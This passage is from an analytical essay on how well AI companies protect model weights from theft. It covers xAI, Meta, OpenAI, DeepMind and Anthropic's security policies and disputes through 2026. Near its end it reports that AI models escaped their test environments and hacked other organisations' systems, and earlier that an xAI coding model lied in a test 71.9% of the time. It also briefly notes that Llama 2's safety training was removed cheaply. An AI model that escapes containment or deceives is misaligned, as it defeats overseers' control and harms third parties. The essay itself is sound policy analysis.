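Stein-Perlman explained why about two weeks later in the AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Few technology companies are that secure, and xAI had given no reason to think it was one of them. On the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot, Grok. The following week Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said an engineer had downloaded its entire code repository. Stein-Perlman argued that this shouldn't be possible at a company with the security xAI claimed, since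 a motivated outsider can gain access through an insider.

The leaked conversations are weak evidence of how well xAI protects its weights, because a company can guard those separately from its customers' chats. The alleged code theft is better evidence. If Musk's account is right, xAI failed to stop an insider from taking something very valuable. That still doesn't prove that someone could steal the weights, since many engineers need access to code but few need the weights.

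Stein-Perlman also described how xAI could back up its claim. It could share information with an auditor who would comment publicly without revealing sensitive details, publish redacted results from testers who had tried to break in, or at least outline its reasons for believing the claim. When he reposted the piece on his blog a week later, he wrote that xAI hadn't replied and that he had heard no disagreement from anyone else.

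The version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong also reported that xAI had already broken another part of the framework. The company had set a 50% limit on how often a model could lie in a particular test. A week after publishing that limit, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The Information reported the finding under the headline *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The test is unrelated to theft, but the episode is a reason to be more skeptical of a framework's unsupported sentence about security.

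### Meta and published weights

Stein-Perlman gave no estimate of Meta's security in either post. In August he wrote only that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were "doing basically nothing on safety", and he gave Meta a zero for security on his scorecard. Stein-Perlman's *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published on 3 February, contains his fullest comment on Meta's plans. He understood Meta to be mostly saying that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, and that if it offered such a model through its own servers, it would make the safeguards reasonably hard to get around.

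Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal published weights, so the important decision is whether to publish them. Publishing allows much the same misuse as theft. Ladish said his research group had removed the safety training from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Security still matters for models awaiting release and for any that Meta decides are too dangerous to publish.

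Stein-Perlman found a loophole in that decision. Meta would measure how much more a model helped an attacker than what was already available, including existing AI models. If a similarly dangerous model was already available, Meta could release its own. The theft of another company's weights might therefore loosen Meta's limits too, if those weights became public.

### Permission to lower the safeguards

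Stein-Perlman expected the companies to abandon their security plans if the plans became too expensive, and pointed out that three of the frameworks allowed for this.

OpenAI's clause was the strictest. OpenAI could lower its own requirements only if it could "rigorously confirm" that a rival had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, and only if lowering them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove that it had.

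Anthropic could lower its safeguards even before a rival passed a capability threshold, if the rival was "on track to imminently pass" it without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

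DeepMind set no such conditions. It described all its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other companies did. xAI had no such clause, but it also had no plans for future security.

The reasoning behind these clauses works better for refusals than for theft. If a rival's chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, another company's refusal to do so achieves little. But a rival's poor security only makes a company's own security pointless if the rival's model is about as good, because a state that wants the best model will still try to steal it from the leading company.

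OpenAI's conditions would also be hard to meet for security. Stein-Perlman noted that a company can't simply demonstrate how secure it is, so OpenAI would struggle to confirm that a rival's protection was worse. The same problem makes it difficult for companies to agree to improve security, because each will reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners.

His general prediction looks fairly accurate so far. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

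### Other estimates of the companies' security

Two people in closer contact with the companies gave estimates similar to Stein-Perlman's. In February 2024, Ladish made an "informed guess" that most of the companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She said a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, while some others were much further behind.

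Thiergart was a little more optimistic than Stein-Perlman, but both of them and Ladish put the typical company well short of SL4. Neither Thiergart nor Ladish cited any measurements, and Thiergart said the companies don't state their levels publicly. The field is small, and all three may have heard the same things from the same security staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

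### Brundage's case for less pessimism

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had made a more hopeful argument earlier in 2025. His *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* responds to people who think protecting AI from the most capable states is impossible or too costly to be worth trying. Stein-Perlman did not quite hold that view, since he wanted companies to prepare for SL5.

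Brundage mainly argued that weights are unusually easy to defend compared with a company's other secrets. The files are huge, and almost nobody, even among researchers, needs to handle them directly. A company could therefore let questions and answers through a data centre while limiting what else can leave, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. He compared the weights to the private keys that secure communication on the internet. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while using them to serve people worldwide.

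He also thought companies could share the costs. Governments could pay for research into chips that protect weights even while the model is running, and for free, well-documented software that lets employees use a model without being able to copy it. Each company would then have less to build for itself.

But Brundage agreed with much of Stein-Perlman's argument. He accepted that a company could not accept a measure that halved its speed, and that what companies were doing would not stop sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he expected very soon. He also conceded that the chip features he was counting on did not yet work for models of commercial size. His case is best read as a reason to think that SL5 could become less burdensome, but it gives little reason to think that any company was on course to reach it.

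He would also have given up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, the ideas behind how a company builds its models, because an employee can memorize them and pass them on in a sentence or two. This leaves a gap in the case for SL5, since a rival that learns the leader's methods may be able to train a comparable model without stealing its weights. Brundage answered that the methods are only useful to someone with enough computing hardware, which is easier to control. The need for hardware would slow a poorly equipped rival, but it would do less to slow a state with plenty of chips.

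### Does theft matter as much as he thought?

Stein-Perlman had once argued even more strongly for security, writing that if the leading company couldn't keep critical models from careless actors, "approximately nothing else matters". Several commenters disagreed. One argued that the greater danger comes from whoever first trains a dangerous model, because a thief will always be behind. Someone replied that a thief could take the weights as soon as training finished. Another commenter thought that even if stolen models were circulating, responsible developers might keep most of the power if they started with most of the computing hardware.

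A more damaging objection was that every company likely to build such AI would just scale up as fast as it could. The case for SL5 depends on a company with a secure lead using some of it to be careful. If none would, theft would still be bad, but it would matter much less, because it would add one more reckless developer to a world that already has several. In 2025, Stein-Perlman claimed only that it is "much easier to tell a story where things go well" if the weights don't spread immediately, not that the leading company would use its lead well.

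Better security could even make the race worse. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if the loser can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a brief advantage and losing isn't as bad. Securing the weights makes the outcome matter more to both sides, so each has more reason to hurry. This effect is plausible, but it depends on governments knowing how secure each other's models are, and even the companies can't easily judge their competitors' security.

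## The companies' replies and later events, September 2025 to December 2026

By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were running Claude, Anthropic's model, in their own data centres while also building AI models themselves. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised strong protection against several kinds of thief, including corporate espionage teams. By September 2025, Stein-Perlman had questioned in a short post whether that protection extended to the companies hosting the weights. He linked to a paper in which Anthropic described what data centres would need to protect a model from people with physical access to the machines.

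In November, Oliver Habryka (2025) developed the argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He wrote that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. He thought that if a senior executive at one of those companies approved a theft, its staff could probably carry it out, because ordinary commercial data centres aren't built to keep out the people who run them. Anthropic had promised to stop corporate spies and had not made an exception for spies working for its hosts, so he concluded that it was probably breaking its own policy.

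He did not expect the theft to happen. He gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. His complaint was that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing. He didn't call the hosting arrangement reckless, and he had long thought Anthropic's security promises were unrealistically ambitious.

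In a postscript, Habryka suggested that the problem had just become worse. Anthropic had announced that day that Microsoft would host Claude, and he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's. He guessed that attackers far less capable than a state might now be able to get the weights, but said he was "really not confident of this".

### Anthropic's replies and the meaning of "insider"

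Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud. "We haven't made exceptions to ASL-3 requirements for any of the named deployments," he wrote, adding that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could take the weights, even with its executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change, which removed sophisticated insiders from the standard, addressed the concern.

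These answers are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same standard in every data centre and that standard could exclude the host's executives.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the RSP at Anthropic, also said that the May change put Habryka's scenario "out of scope". He doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft while AI was anywhere near its current abilities. With models of this kind, he worried mainly about terrorists working alone or in small groups, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough to deal with them.

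Habryka had understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. Karnofsky also included people at partner companies with authorised access, and he thought a US government definition of insider threats supported this reading. Someone in the discussion searched RAND's report for the word. One passage gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies there are other kinds, but almost everywhere else the report mentions only employees.

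Habryka said he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with security backgrounds, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. Stein-Perlman was among those who agreed with Habryka. Karnofsky said he was unconvinced that his reading was the unusual one, but wasn't confident about this either.

Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka first read the policy as excluding 50 to 100 people, and he estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that most of the people covered would be inside Anthropic, and that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

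That reply exposed a second ambiguity in the exclusion, which depended on access to "systems that process model weights". That wording could cover a great many data centre staff, but Karnofsky had been thinking only of people authorised to access the weights themselves. He said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why the policy was worded that way.

Both readings are a problem for Anthropic. If the exclusion covers anyone who can get to the machines, Anthropic has kept its promise, but the promise doesn't include protection against many of its competitors' employees. If the exclusion covers only people with authorised access to the weights, Anthropic also promised to stop attacks by most of the hosts' staff. Karnofsky accepted the second reading and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against those people. But the decision wasn't his, and he didn't know all the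 details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. Habryka thought such protection unlikely, and the exchange ended there.

Others questioned whether Habryka had shown that the hosts' security was inadequate. One commenter said that Amazon's cloud servers are designed to give its staff no way to see customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. In a separate discussion, a critic said that people making the charge had done "zero analysis" of the hosts' other controls, and noted that cloud companies also handle classified work for the US government. Someone replied that Anthropic seemed to be using ordinary data centres, not the classified ones.

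Habryka's best evidence was Anthropic's paper, since a company would have little reason to call for protections that its hosts already had. This evidence is indirect, because Anthropic might have negotiated special arrangements that it could not describe. Neither side produced evidence about the machines that held the weights.

Anthropic's staff argued publicly about AI Lab Watch's judgement of their company's security, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have responded publicly to its judgements of theirs.

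### Anthropic drops its promise to resist states

Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. That version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February. Anthropic has amended it several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July, omits both the list of attackers that the company had promised to stop and the disputed exclusion. It doesn't define "insider" or discuss the staff of cloud companies, so it doesn't resolve the dispute.

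The rewrite also tested Stein-Perlman's prediction that companies would abandon security plans that became too expensive. Anthropic had been the only company to say it would protect its weights from states. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading company should do.

| What the AI can do | Security promised in May 2025 | What Anthropic will do alone (July 2026) | What it recommends for the whole industry (July 2026) |
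|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help develop new types of these weapons | ASL-4, details not yet defined | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Roughly SL4 |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, details not yet defined | Carry out research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers, and log and monitor all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

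The definitions of the two higher thresholds also changed, so the rows match only approximately, but Anthropic clearly moved from requiring itself to have protection against states in place to recommending it. Its position is now close to that of Google DeepMind, which had already been recommending roughly SL4 to the industry without promising to adopt it.

According to GovAI, the change reverses Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker protections and adds stronger ones if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. GovAI stresses that Anthropic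 did not lower any protection it already had.

The recommendation falls short of what Stein-Perlman wanted. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic says a company should be able to argue that stealing its weights wouldn't make even teams backed by top-tier states much more dangerous. Anthropic says this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". But such a model would very likely be a top priority for the strongest states, so it would need SL5.

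Anthropic narrows the gap by excluding some potential thieves. It suggests that companies and countries bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats. If the United States had such a regime, this suggestion would also exempt Anthropic from defending against Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the case Habryka had raised.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic officially argues that if one company pauses to improve its safety measures while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI reports a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger enormous costs or even a pause.

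When Anthropic published the new policy, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without either pausing AI development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same. He didn't think Anthropic should do either alone.

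He was also less sure than before that protecting weights was the best use of a security team's time. Because of the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had worked seriously to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which he considered a reasonable bet. But he worried that the company had neglected duller improvements that would protect it against many kinds of attack.

Karnofsky's account gives some support to the suspicion that Anthropic narrowed its insider rule in May 2025 because it couldn't meet the original one. He wrote that some people had understood ASL-3 to require stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the lower standard, which didn't cover those employees.

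Habryka responded to the rewrite with "I told you so". He said he had repeatedly told people, online and at events, that protection against states was impossible without drastic measures, and to expect Anthropic to change its ASL-4 requirements before it had to meet them. By his account, Anthropic employees dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security staff. He thought the promise had done harm because it convinced people that American companies could keep powerful AI out of China's hands, and they made plans that depended on this.

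Habryka's prediction differed slightly from Stein-Perlman's. Stein-Perlman expected companies to give up on security because of the sacrifices it required, while Habryka thought this particular goal was unachievable from the start. Karnofsky's explanation fits both, since he described a goal that Anthropic could reach only by making sacrifices it was unwilling to make.

Stein-Perlman would probably object to the new policy less than this suggests. He hadn't wanted any company to adopt SL5 alone, and Anthropic's recommendations roughly meet his request that companies describe the security they would want if they had no competitors. Anthropic also now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must discuss whether it is meeting the recommended standards.

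GovAI's researchers similarly changed their view of Anthropic's rewritten policy. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. They still worried that Anthropic was assessing its own work, and that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their policies without becoming more open.

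The forecast is harder to test on those other companies because they had committed to less. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 finding was about safety commitments in general and doesn't show that any of these companies changed what it said about model weights.

### The threshold arrives

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had determined this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In its 9 November report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain.

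This is the strongest evidence for Stein-Perlman's forecast. Under the May 2025 policy, a model that reached the equivalent threshold would have needed protection against states, but by the time Anthropic said it had reached the new threshold, its policy required research into such protection. Anthropic had launched the research projects by April 2026, but such projects don't protect the weights until they produce defences the company can use.

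Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is close to the tripling at which Stein-Perlman thought SL5 would be necessary, but the two are measured differently. Stein-Perlman considered only how much the AI helps, while Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count its threshold as met if AI was greatly speeding up its research but overall progress was constant or slowing for other reasons. If a shortage of chips was holding progress back, for example, AI could reach Stein-Perlman's threshold before Anthropic's.

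Stein-Perlman's trigger looks further away by another measure. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. If this simply relieved staff of 26% of their work, they could do about a third more in the same time. By the same calculation, Claude would have to take over 90% of the work to make them ten times as productive, as in his scenario. This rough calculation leaves out the help Claude gives with work that people lead. The share had also risen fast, from under 1% in February. Even if his trigger is still a year or two away, he thought a company would need at least that long to reach SL5.

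On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's policy didn't require the pause. Dario Amodei announced it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argued that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as whether developers are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

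The pause is evidence against the view that a company will always put speed ahead of security. It does less to prevent theft, because an unreleased model is still on Anthropic's servers. Holding a model back might keep it out of some of the hosts' data centres, but a state that wanted help with AI research would want the unreleased models most.

### Will outsiders check the weights?

Two years after METR suggested placing an employee inside a company to observe, companies began to allow this. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

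It is not clear that any of these organisations will examine how well the companies protect their weights. They mainly study what AI models can do and how they behave. Access to internal documents and staff would help an assessor check whether a company follows its own security rules, but judging whether those rules would stop a skilled thief takes people who know how to break into networks.

A different security problem led to the outside reviews of 2026. In July, Anthropic revealed that its models had got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI published an independent METR review of its incidents, and Anthropic said it was planning one, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Such a review can show whether a company can contain its own AI, which was part of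 what Stein-Perlman had meant by "containment", but it provides little evidence about whether an outsider could break in.

Anthropic's policy could also let outside reviewers judge the company's case for its security from details that the public can't see. If a Risk Report covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold, and the public version leaves out important information, outside reviewers must receive an almost complete version. They then publish their opinion of its reasoning. Risk Reports have to describe security measures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a short section on model weight security in an appendix about monitoring its own AI systems.

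The November announcement may not have made such a review compulsory, though. The rule applies when a particular model reaches the threshold, but Anthropic had based its determination on models it expected to build. The policy requires reviewers to have experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but not in computer security, and it doesn't require them to test the defences themselves.

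Auditors arranged through the White House could examine more companies. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under voluntary commitments signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Whether the auditors look at weight security may depend on those standards.
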